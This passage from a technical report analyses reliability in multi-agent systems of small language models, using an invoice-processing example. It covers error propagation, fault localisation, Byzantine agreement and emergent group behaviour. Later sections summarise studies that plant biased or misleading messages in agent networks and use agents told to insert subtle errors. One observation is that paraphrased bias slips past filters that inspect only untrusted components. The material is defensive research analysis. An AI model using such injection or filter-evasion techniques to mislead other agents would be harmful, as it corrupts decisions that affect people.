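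The method fails when a model is consistently wrong, so the choice of members matters. For a candidate group $G$, the selection procedure maximizes

$$\text{UnionAcc}(G) - \lambda\,\text{Contradiction}(G)$$

The first term is the share of practice questions that at least one member gets right. The second is the share on which one member gives the same wrong answer every time while another is right, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalize such conflicts. A model that is weaker than another in every subject adds nothing to the first term and can lower the score by increasing the second.

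With two well-chosen models, SLM-MUX beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on GPQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and matched it on MATH, a harder set. It also beat the better of its two members by up to 6.7 percentage points. This is the best evidence that a combination of small models can replace a larger one on questions with short answers. But Wang and colleagues count models with 24 and 27 billion parameters as small, and one of the pairs they highlight joins a 24-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one. SLM-MUX also draws several answers from each member, so a fair comparison would be with a 72-billion-parameter model that also uses repeated sampling.

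Zhang and Yao (2026), in *OrchSLM*, stayed within the limit used here. Their pool held seven models, none with more than nine billion parameters. All the models answered independently, and the authors then compared many rules for choosing among the stored answers. One setting controls how much the rule trusts each model, based on its earlier accuracy $\text{acc}_i$:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{acc}_i^{\,\kappa}}{\sum_j \text{acc}_j^{\,\kappa}}$$

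With $\kappa = 0$, every model has the same weight. As $\kappa$ rises, weight shifts to the most accurate models. If one model has been right 80% of the time and six others 60%, then with $\kappa = 10$ the best model has about 18 times the weight of each of the others and outvotes all six together.

Trusting some models more than others mattered more than any other setting. It raised the best score from 73.4% to 79.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark and from 39.1% to 43.3% on GPQA. On MATH-500, always using the strongest model was close to the best possible rule. These figures come from the best of many settings, so an operator who has to choose settings in advance should expect slightly lower scores.

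A larger gap remained between the share of questions that at least one model in the pool got right and the score of the best rule, as the table shows.

| Benchmark | Some model was right | Best rule | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.4% | 79.4% | 6.0 |
| GSM8K | 97.6% | 91.7% | 5.9 |
| GPQA | 78.5% | 43.3% | 35.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 84.2% | 64.0% | 20.2 |

Zhang and Yao interpret the gap on GPQA as a failure to identify correct answers that the pool already contains. This is only partly convincing, because much of the apparent hidden knowledge may be luck, and no rule can pick out a lucky guess. GPQA questions have four options, so seven models guessing randomly and independently would include the right one 87% of the time, more than the 78.5% observed. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so seven guesses would include the right one only about 52% of the time, and the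 gap there is more meaningful. The two mathematics benchmarks require written answers that are hard to guess, so their gaps of about six points are a better estimate of what a perfect rule could add.

Adding models increased the share of questions that at least one model got right, but the accuracy of the final choice usually peaked with three or four models. Further models added a few new correct answers but also consistent wrong ones. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, several models often supported the answer the rule selected, yet removing them left accuracy unchanged or improved it. An operator should therefore judge each model by how accuracy changes when it is removed, not by how often it agrees with the final answer.

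### When substitution holds

Arrangement is most likely to replace capable components when the operator can divide the task before any model starts work, and when each part needs little of the information used in the others. Comparing an invoice with a purchase order and looking up a bank account meet these conditions. Negotiating with a supplier doesn't, because each reply depends on everything that came before.

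Each part of the task must also be something one small component can do. The operator can test this by running the component alone on examples of that part, with any database or search tool it needs to look up missing facts. If it usually fails, adding more copies will rarely help. If only one part is too hard, a larger model can do that part while small ones do the rest. On present evidence, this is safer than using only small models.

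The results must be easy to combine. Adding up separate findings is easy, and so is choosing among answers that a program can check. If no program can check the answers, the operator should give most weight to the model with the best record on that task and keep the group to three or four models.

Finally, the total savings from cheaper calls must exceed the cost of the additional calls, including the search for a good arrangement and the large model's share of the work. The first comparison for the invoice system is with a single small agent that has the same tools, a planning step, summaries in place of its full history, and the whole team's budget. If that agent handles invoices as well as the team does, the firm has no performance reason to run the team.

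## How errors and corrupted messages spread

A team's success rate doesn't show what happens to a mistake inside the team. If the bank checker in the invoice system misreads one digit of an account number, the orchestrator may catch the error or send the payment to the wrong account. The outcome depends on how each component handles a wrong message, which several studies have measured directly.

### From a fault to a failure

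A fault is a defect in a component, such as a bank-details checker that uses an outdated copy of the supplier register. An error is a wrong output, such as a report that an account is correct when it isn't. Another component adopts the error when it relies on that report, and a cascade occurs when adopted errors reach parts of the system far from the source. A failure occurs when the whole task goes wrong, such as when a payment goes to the wrong account.

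Each of these can occur without leading to the next. The outdated register causes no error until a supplier changes banks. The orchestrator may never act on a wrong report if the order checker has already found a reason to hold the invoice. The task can also fail when no component is faulty, for example if the operator never told any of them to look for invoices the firm has already paid. Much of the apparent disagreement among studies of how errors spread arises because they count different things.

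### An error in a chain

Suppose a message passes along a line of components. Each one turns a correct message into a wrong one with probability $a$, and repairs a wrong one with probability $c$. If $e_i$ is the probability that the message is wrong after $i$ components, then

$$e_{i+1} = (1-c)\,e_i + a\,(1-e_i)$$

If each component corrupts a correct message with probability $a = 0.02$ and fixes a wrong one with probability $c = 0.10$, the error rate climbs from zero to 12% after ten components and levels off near 17%. Without correction, it reaches 64% after 50 components and keeps rising towards 100%. A chain of components can therefore limit the error rate even if each one misses nine out of ten errors.

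The ceiling is $a/(a+c)$, so it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Either halving the rate of new errors to 1% or doubling the rate of correction to 20% lowers the ceiling to 9%.

By the same equation, adding a component as a reviewer reduces errors only if the incoming error rate is above $a/(a+c)$. The component in the example would reduce a 30% error rate in drafts to 28.4%. If only 5% of the drafts were wrong, it would raise the rate to 6.4%, because it would spoil more correct drafts than it repaired wrong ones.

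### An error in a network

In a chain, each message has one reader. Suppose instead that each message has $m$ readers, and that each reader adopts an error with probability $q$ and repeats it in its own messages. One error then produces on average

$$R = mq$$

new ones, and a cascade can grow if $R$ is greater than 1. With four readers and a 0.2 chance of adoption, $R$ is 0.8, and the error reaches about five components on average, including its source, before it dies out. If the chance of adoption is 0.4, $R$ is 1.6, and the fifth round of messages adds about ten new adopters. Growth is still not certain, because the first few readers may all reject the error. With these numbers, it dies out by itself in about 23% of cases.

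Both models treat every message as either right or wrong and keep the probabilities fixed, although a component that reads a claim from three neighbours is more likely to believe it than one that reads it once. They also assume that components err independently, but copies of the same model do not. The network model assumes that an error always reaches components it has not reached before, but in a real network neighbours overlap and the number of components is limited. Neither model includes the final decision, which a vote or a program may still get right. The models are more useful for choosing what to measure in a system than for forecasting how it will behave.

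### What the amplification figures measure

The best-known figures on error spread come from Kim and colleagues, who report that independent systems amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralized systems 7.8 times, hybrid systems 5.1 times and centralized systems 4.4 times. The first figure can't mean that an independent team gives 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, although many readers will take it that way. The single agent already failed on 53% of tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often.

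The figures are estimates from execution traces, the logs of what each agent did. Kim and colleagues define this measure as the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, and they infer it from the tokens in the logs. They assign one value to each arrangement and use it for all six benchmarks. A separate measure compares failed tasks:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

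where $P$ is the share of tasks completed. The paper puts this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Its own average success rates give 1.18 for independent systems, but only 1.03 for hybrid, 1.01 for centralized and 0.98 for decentralized ones. On these averages, only the independent teams fail noticeably more often than one agent.

Kim and colleagues attribute the figure of 17.2 to individual mistakes that cascade to the final output, but this explanation is also doubtful. The components of an independent system never read one another's work, so none can adopt another's error, and Kim and colleagues counted no coordination failures in these systems. The trace measure's direct effect on performance in their fitted model is also indistinguishable from zero ($p = 0.658$).

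The count of errors by type is more informative. Numerical drift occurs when small mistakes accumulate until a calculation is more than 5% off, and omitted context occurs when an agent ignores something established earlier.

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | not given |
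| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | not given |
| Coordination failure | none | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Teams in which some component reads the others' work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, while teams whose members worked independently made 4.6% more. How much worse an independent team does than one agent depends on the measure. It has 17.2 times the estimated extra work, 1.18 times as many failed tasks and 1.05 times as many factual errors.

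As the hybrid column shows, adding links let rounding errors pass from one component to the next. Components also misread messages or received conflicting assignments far more often than in the simpler arrangements. All nine models are commercial, and their sizes are unpublished. A small orchestrator would probably catch fewer errors than they did.

### Three agents rewriting one answer

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tracks unsupported claims through chains of two and three agents. The first agent wrote about one of ten topics, such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, and wrote a new version. The researchers split every answer into single claims and compared each claim with reference facts. They combined this comparison with a language model's judgement to produce a hallucination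 score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

Errors shrank along the chains. Over 250 three-agent chains, the average error score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, an amplification (last score divided by first) of about 0.64. In 250 two-agent chains, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

Jamshidi and colleagues also matched each claim with its counterpart in the next agent's answer, which shows where the improvement came from.

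| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed unsupported | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| It disappeared | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| A true claim became distorted, unsupported or disappeared | 3.8% |
| Its meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Agents corrected errors much more often than they amplified them. But factual accuracy fell slightly across the chain of three agents, from 0.789 to 0.769, because some of the improvement in hallucination scores came from removing content, and answers with fewer and vaguer claims contain fewer detectable errors. A single agent that could look up documents had a hallucination score of 0.352, worse than the chain's, but a higher accuracy of 0.815.

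The choice of models weakens the main result further. The study used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, none of them small. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for the first position in the chain, and LLaMA's equals the average for the third position to six decimal places. GPT-5.3 therefore seems to have written first every time, and LLaMA last. If LLaMA simply makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3, the score would have fallen even if the earlier drafts had no effect on LLaMA's output.

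The size of each step is consistent with this. The published averages imply a score of about 0.352 for the middle agent, so the second handover lowered the score slightly more than the first. In a chain of equally good reviewers whose score approaches a ceiling or a floor, each step should be smaller than the one before. Jamshidi and colleagues propose an equation that follows this pattern and describe chains of five and seven agents that could have tested it, but they give no results for those chains.

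A further comparison varied the order of the models. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 (lower is better). GPT-5.3 scored around 0.42 when it wrote first, so reading other models' drafts probably helped. Measuring how much would require LLaMA's score when it writes alone, which the paper does not report.

### Predicting the spread from single components

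An operator who could measure how each component treats a wrong message might be able to predict what the whole system will do. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this, called REPA, in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They ran each task twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and had a language model score how much the two runs differed at the input and output of every component. The scores cover factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the source text and irrelevant content.

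For each component $v$, REPA then estimates two tables of numbers from these pairs of runs:

$$\hat{x}_v^{\text{in}} = A_v \hat{f}_v, \qquad \hat{x}_v^{\text{out}} = M_v \hat{x}_v^{\text{in}}$$

Here $\hat{f}_v$ contains the differences in the messages from earlier components, and also the planted difference if it reaches this component directly. The table $A_v$ describes how these combine in the component's input, and $M_v$ describes how much of the combined difference survives in its output. $M_v$ also allows one kind of error to turn into another, as when a wrong fact in the input leads to irrelevant content in the output.

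The method predicts the effect on the final answer by multiplying these tables along each route through the system and adding the results. Suppose there is only one kind of error, and the invoice reader passes on 90% of a planted difference. The bank checker passes on 50% of what it receives, the order checker 20%, and the orchestrator 80%. The final answer then changes by $0.9 \times (0.5 + 0.2) \times 0.8$, or about half of the original difference.

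Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions that require combining facts from several documents, using six arrangements including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. They used Qwen models with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters, the smallest of which is within this report's size limit. REPA ranked the test conditions by how strongly the final answer would change, and its ranking correlated with the measured one at 0.83 to 0.85. The correlation was 0.36 to 0.58 for a simpler method that relates the planted error to the final answer without considering the components in between.

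REPA predicts the order of the conditions much better than the size of the changes. Its average error in size was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. On a wider set of ten topics, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The predictions also depend on the model that scores the differences. Its scores agreed well with those of two stronger models for factual errors, but less well for hallucinations. This check did not cover the earlier scoring procedure that produced the predictions.

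REPA predicts how much the content changes, not the probability of failure. Many words in an invoice summary can change and the payment can still be right, while one changed digit can make it wrong.

### When passing work on corrects it

In the experiments behind REPA, planting an error in the input that the components shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one component received the error. For example, an error in the shared input lowered the accuracy of a densely connected group of 14-billion-parameter models from 38% to 8%.

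This is probably because an error in one component leaves the others with a correct version to compare it with. If one checker misreads a digit, another can catch the mistake by reading the original page. But if the invoice itself is forged, all three checkers start from the same false account number, so comparing their results won't reveal the problem. They can detect the forgery only by checking the supplier register, which the forger could not change.

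A component tends to correct errors in the work it receives when it can check that work against something the error has not affected, such as the original document, an independent record or a program that can test the answer. Using a different base model can also help, though less reliably. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original prompt and used three different models, conditions that favour correction. Errors tend to multiply when a component receives only a summary, which may omit the details that would reveal the mistake, and many other components then rely on its output.

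A small model used as a reviewer probably corrects fewer errors than a large one and introduces more of its own, which raises $a/(a+c)$, the threshold below which it does harm. An operator can measure both probabilities by giving the component 100 correct drafts and 100 wrong ones, then counting how many correct drafts it spoils and how many wrong ones it repairs. Yu and colleagues found that about 100 measurements per component gave reasonably stable estimates. The operator's measurements apply only to the kinds of error in the test, so the wrong drafts should come from real mistakes in the system's logs.

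### Finding the component at fault

After a failure, the operator needs to know what to repair. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues published a taxonomy of failures called MAST, which they built by reading the logs of multi-agent systems, mostly ones that ran on large models. It has 14 failure modes in three groups:

- **Specification:** the design or instructions are at fault, for example when an agent has no clear rule for when to stop.
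- **Misalignment between agents:** an agent withholds information that another needs, or ignores what another has told it.
- **Verification:** the system ends too early, or checks its result badly or not at all.

Human annotators who applied the taxonomy agreed well, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The taxonomy is a useful reminder that a team can fail even when none of its members gives a wrong answer. In the invoice system, the bank checker may detect an unknown account but not report it because its instructions don't tell it to. Adding that instruction would be cheaper than replacing the checker's model with a better one.

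A taxonomy classifies failures but does not identify which component caused them. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, tests whether language models can find the responsible component from the logs. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. Across failures from 127 systems, the best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%.

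The difficulty is that an error leaves traces everywhere downstream, so the component with the most visibly wrong output is often only repeating what it was told. Yu and colleagues address this by subtracting the inherited part. They measure how much the work of each component $v$ has deteriorated compared with a healthy run, $\Delta h_v$, and calculate

$$r_v = \max\Bigl(0,\; \Delta h_v - \sum_{u} w_{vu}\,\Delta h_u\Bigr)$$

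where the sum covers the components that send messages to $v$, and $w_{vu}$ is the usual effect of a decline in $u$ on $v$. Suppose the bank checker's work has declined by 0.6 and the orchestrator's by 0.5, and the weight between them is 0.8. The bank checker explains 0.48 of the orchestrator's decline, which leaves only 0.02 unexplained. If nothing upstream of the bank checker has changed, its own score remains 0.6, so the operator should repair the bank checker.

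In a test with the 14-billion-parameter model, this method found the source 77% of the time, compared with 43% when choosing by the local change alone. It also lowered the false alarm rate from 23% to 5%. In a separate repair test, the researchers disabled a component's function and let each method restore one component's prompt. Accuracy rose from about 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%.

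The faults in the localization test were easy to recognise because the disabled component wrote a placeholder instead of an answer. The measure of decline checked only for missing content, so a component that fluently reported a wrong account number would show no decline. The method also needs a healthy run of the same task for comparison, which an operator may not have after a real failure.

### Agreement when some components are dishonest

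Besides making honest mistakes, a component may send false messages because an attacker controls it, a vendor built it badly, or it has read a document written to mislead it. Distributed computing researchers call such a component Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. A Byzantine component can behave in any way, including sending different messages to different neighbours.

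If $f$ of $n$ components are Byzantine and nobody can prove who sent which message, the honest ones can be sure of reaching agreement only if

$$n \ge 3f + 1$$

A system of 100 components can tolerate 33 dishonest ones. Suppose each component must decide after hearing from a group of others. It cannot wait for more than 67 answers, because the 33 dishonest components may stay silent. Any two groups of 67 share at least 34 members, and at most 33 of those are dishonest. At least one honest component therefore belongs to both groups, and since it tells everyone the same thing, the two groups cannot settle on different values. With 34 dishonest components, two groups of 66 may share only 32 members, all of whom could be lying. Digital signatures allow a system to tolerate more dishonest components, provided messages arrive within a known time.

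The guarantee is only that the honest components will agree, and that if they all start with the same value, they will keep it. It does not ensure that the value is correct, so if they all start with the same wrong account number, they will agree on that number.

Even this guarantee is weaker for language models, because the classical protocols count identical values and language models can express one answer in many ways. If one component writes "hold the invoice" and another writes "pay once the bank confirms", a program cannot determine whether they agree. The operator can use another model to decide, but that model may also be faulty. Restricting each answer to "pay" or "hold" and an account number restores exact comparison, but the protocol then protects only those fields, not the reasons behind them.

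The bound also limits the number of faulty components without accounting for what they have in common. If all 100 run on one base model that misreads a certain invoice layout, they are all faulty whenever that layout appears. A system with four base models, each running 25 components, would tolerate a flaw in any one model but not a flaw shared by two. Models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

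A language model that starts out honest can change its answer after reading a persuasive false message, whereas the classical theory assumes that an honest component follows the protocol no matter what it reads. The number of components sending false messages can therefore grow during a run, so an operator who counts 33 suspicious components beforehand may have more by the end.

### One biased message in five networks

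*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi et al., 2026) measured how far such a message travels. The researchers connected five agents in five ways and had them predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, will reoffend, or will return to hospital, using 1,000 cases for each question. At a chosen point, they replaced one or more agents' answers with biased ones, always yes for men and no for women, and added a stereotyped justification. They then compared every later decision with the corresponding decision in the same run without the replacement. The models had 8 to 35 billion parameters and included Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which count as small in this report.

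The two sequential networks, a chain and a cycle, were the most vulnerable. With Qwen3-8B, bias in the first agent of the chain changed about 25% of the second agent's decisions, and bias in the second agent changed 32% of the third's. For most models, bias had a larger effect when it was injected closer to the agent that made the final decision, because fewer agents remained to dilute it.

A fully connected network and a mesh, in which each agent has three neighbours, were much more robust. Their decisions changed little until the researchers replaced the answers of four of the five agents, and even then only 12% of Qwen3-8B's later decisions changed in the fully connected network and 10% in the mesh. In the star network, bias at the hub changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions, while bias in up to three outer agents had almost no effect on the hub's final decision.

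This contradicts the simple network model, which predicts the largest cascades where each message reaches the most agents. The model assumes a fixed chance of adoption. But in a fully connected group of five, an agent receives one biased message alongside three others, while in a chain the next agent receives only the biased message. The chance of adoption therefore seems to depend on the share of an agent's incoming messages that are corrupted, as well as on what the message contains.

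However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the connections. In the fully connected network and the mesh, every agent made a decision before reading any other agent's answer, and a majority vote produced the final decision. In the chain, every agent after the first decided only once, after reading its predecessor's answer. A fairer test would have each agent in the chain decide alone, then read its predecessor's answer and reconsider. Chataigner and colleagues recommend independent first decisions as a safeguard. The cycle offers some support for this, because its first agent decides again at the end, and that agent's final decisions changed less than those of the last agent in the chain.

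The models also reacted differently. Qwen3-8B tended to adopt the bias. In the sequential networks, Gemma-4-12B often changed its decisions but not in any consistent direction, and Gemma-4-26B moved away from the bias. When the researchers injected random answers into networks of Qwen3-8B, many decisions changed but few moved towards the bias. Any unexpected message can therefore change this model's decisions, but the biased content moves them towards the bias. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size, generally showed smaller changes in fairness, so an operator cannot infer a model's resistance to bias from its parameter count.

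Two results are a warning to anyone who audits such a system. In a chain of Gemma-4-12B agents, an injection changed up to 20% of the final decisions, but the measure of fairness between men and women hardly moved because the changes in the two groups were similar or cancelled out. Some Qwen3-8B agents explicitly rejected reasoning from gender in their justifications but still reversed their decision in the biased direction. They reinterpreted the evidence, for instance by dismissing a woman's education as insufficient after earlier accepting it.

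In the cycle, bias in the fifth agent, which reports directly to the first, changed about 14% of the first agent's final decisions, while bias in the fourth agent, whose message the fifth had to pass on in its own words, changed 28%. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that a model can recognise an openly biased message more easily than a paraphrase by an honest intermediary. If so, a filter that inspects only messages from untrusted components will miss the more harmful paraphrase.

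### Weighting components by their record

If some components are unreliable, the system can learn to trust them less. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a credibility score that starts at a default such as 0.5 and changes after every question:

$$\text{CrS}_t = \text{CrS}_{t-1}\,(1 + \eta \cdot \text{CSc} \cdot r_t)$$

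The reward $r_t$ runs from −1 for a misleading team answer to 1 for a good one. CSc measures how much this agent contributed to the answer, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the scores change. A coordinator then gives more weight to agents with higher scores.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and the team keeps giving wrong answers, each with a reward of −1. The weight of an agent that contributes 0.4 to each answer falls from 0.5 to 0.22 after 20 questions. The weight of a dissenting agent that contributes only 0.1 falls to 0.41, almost twice as much as the first agent's. Honest agents can therefore gain influence relative to the others even while the team is failing.

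The researchers estimate each agent's contribution in two ways. When the agents don't communicate, the researchers calculate how much the reward changes when an agent's answer is added to every possible subset of the others, and take an average of these changes, known in game theory as the Shapley value. The number of calculations grows exponentially with the size of the team. When the agents do communicate, leaving one out would also change what the others write, so a language model reads the conversation and estimates each agent's contribution.

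The experiments used three small models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). Three of the five agents in every team had instructions to introduce subtle errors. On school mathematics problems, credibility scores raised a Llama team in a chain from 23% to 43% correct, and a Qwen team with randomly chosen links from 65% to 75.5%. Ebrahimi and colleagues claim gains for every model on every benchmark, but in their results a Mistral chain lost 7 percentage points on open research questions. Even with credibility scores, Mistral teams solved only 12% to 13% of the mathematics problems.

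The Byzantine bound allows only one dishonest member in a team of five, far fewer than the three in this case. The method can exceed that bound because it adds two things the classical problem rules out: a coordinator that everyone trusts and outside feedback on whether each answer was good. In these experiments, the feedback came from GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than any of the agents, so much of the protection may come from this judge. An operator with a reliable judge for every answer should also test the simpler option of letting it choose among the agents' answers directly.

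In the invoice system, feedback of this kind would often come late. A program can catch arithmetic errors at once by adding the lines, but the firm may learn that it paid the wrong account only when the real supplier complains weeks later. Until then, the component that approved the payment keeps its score. A good record also offers little protection if someone compromises a component after the firm has come to trust it. If all the components share a flaw in their base model, their scores will rise and fall together and won't show which answer to believe.

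## Behaviour that belongs to the group and not to its parts

The invoice system as a whole can be less reliable or less limited than its individual checkers, even if the operator has tested each one, limited its permissions and tracked its record. This can happen without any component breaking a rule or receiving a false message.

### Three consistent checkers and an inconsistent system

Suppose the firm pays an invoice only if the invoice is valid and the supplier is approved. Three components each judge both conditions and conclude whether the firm should pay. A program then takes a majority vote on each condition and on the conclusion.

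| | The invoice is valid | The supplier is approved | Both hold, so pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | yes | yes | yes |
| Component B | yes | no | no |
| Component C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every component reasons correctly from its own judgements, but a majority accepts each condition while a majority also rejects the payment that follows from them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised it as the discursive dilemma.

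The operator has to decide which votes count. If the program takes votes on the two conditions and derives the conclusion itself, it pays this invoice. If it counts only the votes on the conclusion, it holds the invoice. Suppose each component judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently of everything else. The two methods then pay the following shares of invoices:

| Invoice | Voting on the conditions | Voting on the conclusion |
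|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 80% | 70% |
| One condition fails | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Both conditions fail | 1.1% | 0.5% |

When the models vote on the conditions, the firm pays more good invoices but also more bad ones. The two methods give different results exactly when the dilemma arises, which here happens on about 10% of good invoices. A firm that worries more about wrong payments than late ones should have the models vote on the conclusion.

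In 2002 List and Pettit proved that a voting rule cannot avoid this problem if it meets three conditions: it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgements, treats all voters alike, and settles every statement in the same way from the votes on that statement alone. Any such rule will sometimes produce an incomplete or inconsistent set of judgements. The operator therefore has to give something up. The program can ignore the votes on the conclusion, let one component decide everything, or leave the contradictory cases undecided and send them to a clerk.

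Suppose there is a third condition, that the goods must have arrived, and each checker rejects a different one of the three. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so a program that counts the votes on each condition separately pays the invoice, although all three checkers would have held it. Nobody will find a faulty component in the logs, because the counting rule caused the payment. This result does not depend on the size or skill of the models.

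### When a group counts as an agent

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that a suitably organised group can be an agent in its own right. A group that keeps its judgements consistent must sometimes adopt a judgement that most of its members reject, so counting the members' answers to a question can't establish the group's position on it. *Beyond Personhood* (2024), which applies their definition to AI, explains that the broader aim of *Group Agency* is to establish whether people can hold organised groups to standards similar to those for individuals.

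In October 2026, in *Q&A*, Franklin and Rachman (2026) asked List about swarms of AI agents, and he explained the conditions for agency again. An agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment in pursuit of them. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd flowing through a public space does not, even though it may show patterns that no individual intended.

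The centralized invoice system seems to qualify as an agent, because it keeps a record of accounts and orders, has a rule for which invoices to pay, and can send money. The independent version is more doubtful, because its aggregator can report contradictory findings without settling what the system as a whole takes to be true. But the conditions are easy to meet. *Beyond Personhood* points out that List and Pettit's standard example of an agent is a simple robot, so a single component with access to the payment interface could qualify too. Calling a system an agent therefore doesn't imply that it is intelligent, conscious or dangerous.

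List told Rachman and Franklin, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that organised groups are arguably the first artificial agents, with the Roman Catholic Church among the oldest still in existence. He thinks that long experience with corporations offers a template for AI, including for harms for which nobody in particular is responsible, though he does not claim that all of it carries over. Franklin asked whether the AI incidents of 2026 were early signs of group agency or still the work of collections of individual agents. List called the phenomena scary for society and fascinating to study. As an example of pooling judgements, he described a 1990s study in which the political scientist Nicholas Miller marked an imaginary student who gave the most common answer in the class to every exam question. This student scored far above the average of the real students.

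Miller's student outperforms the people who make it up, but it has no goals and takes no actions, so it is not an agent under List's conditions. Evidence that a group of models outperforms its members is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the group is an agent.

### The case against a group mind

Descriptions of AI swarms often go further than List does. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher quoted in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, compares them to a colony of bees, which he says "may even be better viewed as having one single mind". The opposing view is that the single mind is a metaphor that adds nothing to a description of the parts and their links. In the invoice example, the votes and the counting rule together determine whether the system pays. An engineer who knows both doesn't need a group mind to explain the result, and would change the counting rule to get a different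 one.

List and Pettit can accept all of this. They agree that the members' attitudes and the way the group is organised determine what the group does, but they claim that the group's view on one statement does not follow from the members' views on that statement. The remaining dispute is whether a description of the group is ever useful once the members and their organisation have been fully described. It can be useful for prediction. If the firm replaces all three checkers with newer models, an auditor who has traced no messages can still expect the system to hold invoices from unapproved suppliers.

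Experiments on conformity are the best evidence for the opposing view. In a 2026 study described in ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Giordano De Marzo and colleagues gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. They then showed one agent at a time what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. Most of the ten models still tended to follow it, and small majorities could grow until the whole group agreed.

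One number, which the researchers call the majority force, was enough to describe each model. The same mathematics describes a magnet, in which many atoms line up in one direction. In the standard form of that model, an agent chooses an option with probability

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \tanh(\beta m)\bigr)$$

where $m$ is the share of the group that holds the option minus the share that holds the other, $\beta$ is the majority force, and $\tanh$ is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose 60% of a group holds option A, so that $m = 0.2$. With $\beta = 1.5$, the next agent chooses A with probability 0.65, and the majority tends to grow. With $\beta = 0.8$, the probability is 0.58, and the majority tends to shrink. A small change in how each agent responds can therefore decide whether a large group agrees or stays divided.

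This explains the group's behaviour through the agents and the links between them, without assuming a group mind. But an operator who tests each agent alone will never observe $\beta$, because it appears only when an agent can see what others have chosen. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues write that interaction produces failures that "cannot be reduced to individual agents". That is right if it refers to agents tested in isolation, but too strong if it also rules out explaining the failures by how agents respond to one another.

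In a second experiment, Ariel Flint, Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues had language models play the naming game, in which randomly paired agents each pick a word from a shared pool and earn a reward if they pick the same one. Each agent sees only its own recent rounds. NERDS (2026), a Copenhagen research group involved in the study, reports that the populations could amplify a preference the agents already had, develop a preference when the individual agents had none, or settle on the word their own members disfavoured.

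Larger populations were more predictable in every combination of model and words, but the size at which one outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. A test with ten agents may therefore not show how a thousand will behave. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) concludes that asking whether a single model behaves well is "the wrong size" of question for a world of interacting agents. His results support that, at least for conventions, where no answer is better than another.

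The two studies also found opposite effects of group size. In De Marzo's experiment, each model had a size limit beyond which agreement became exponentially unlikely. The limit was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. In the naming game, larger groups settled more reliably. The set-ups differ in several ways, as players in the naming game met in pairs, had a memory and earned rewards for matching. An operator cannot assume that adding components always has the same effect on how uniform a group is.

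### General capability from a patchwork

If a group can do things that none of its members would do, it may also manage tasks that none of them can do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis is that this capability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself.

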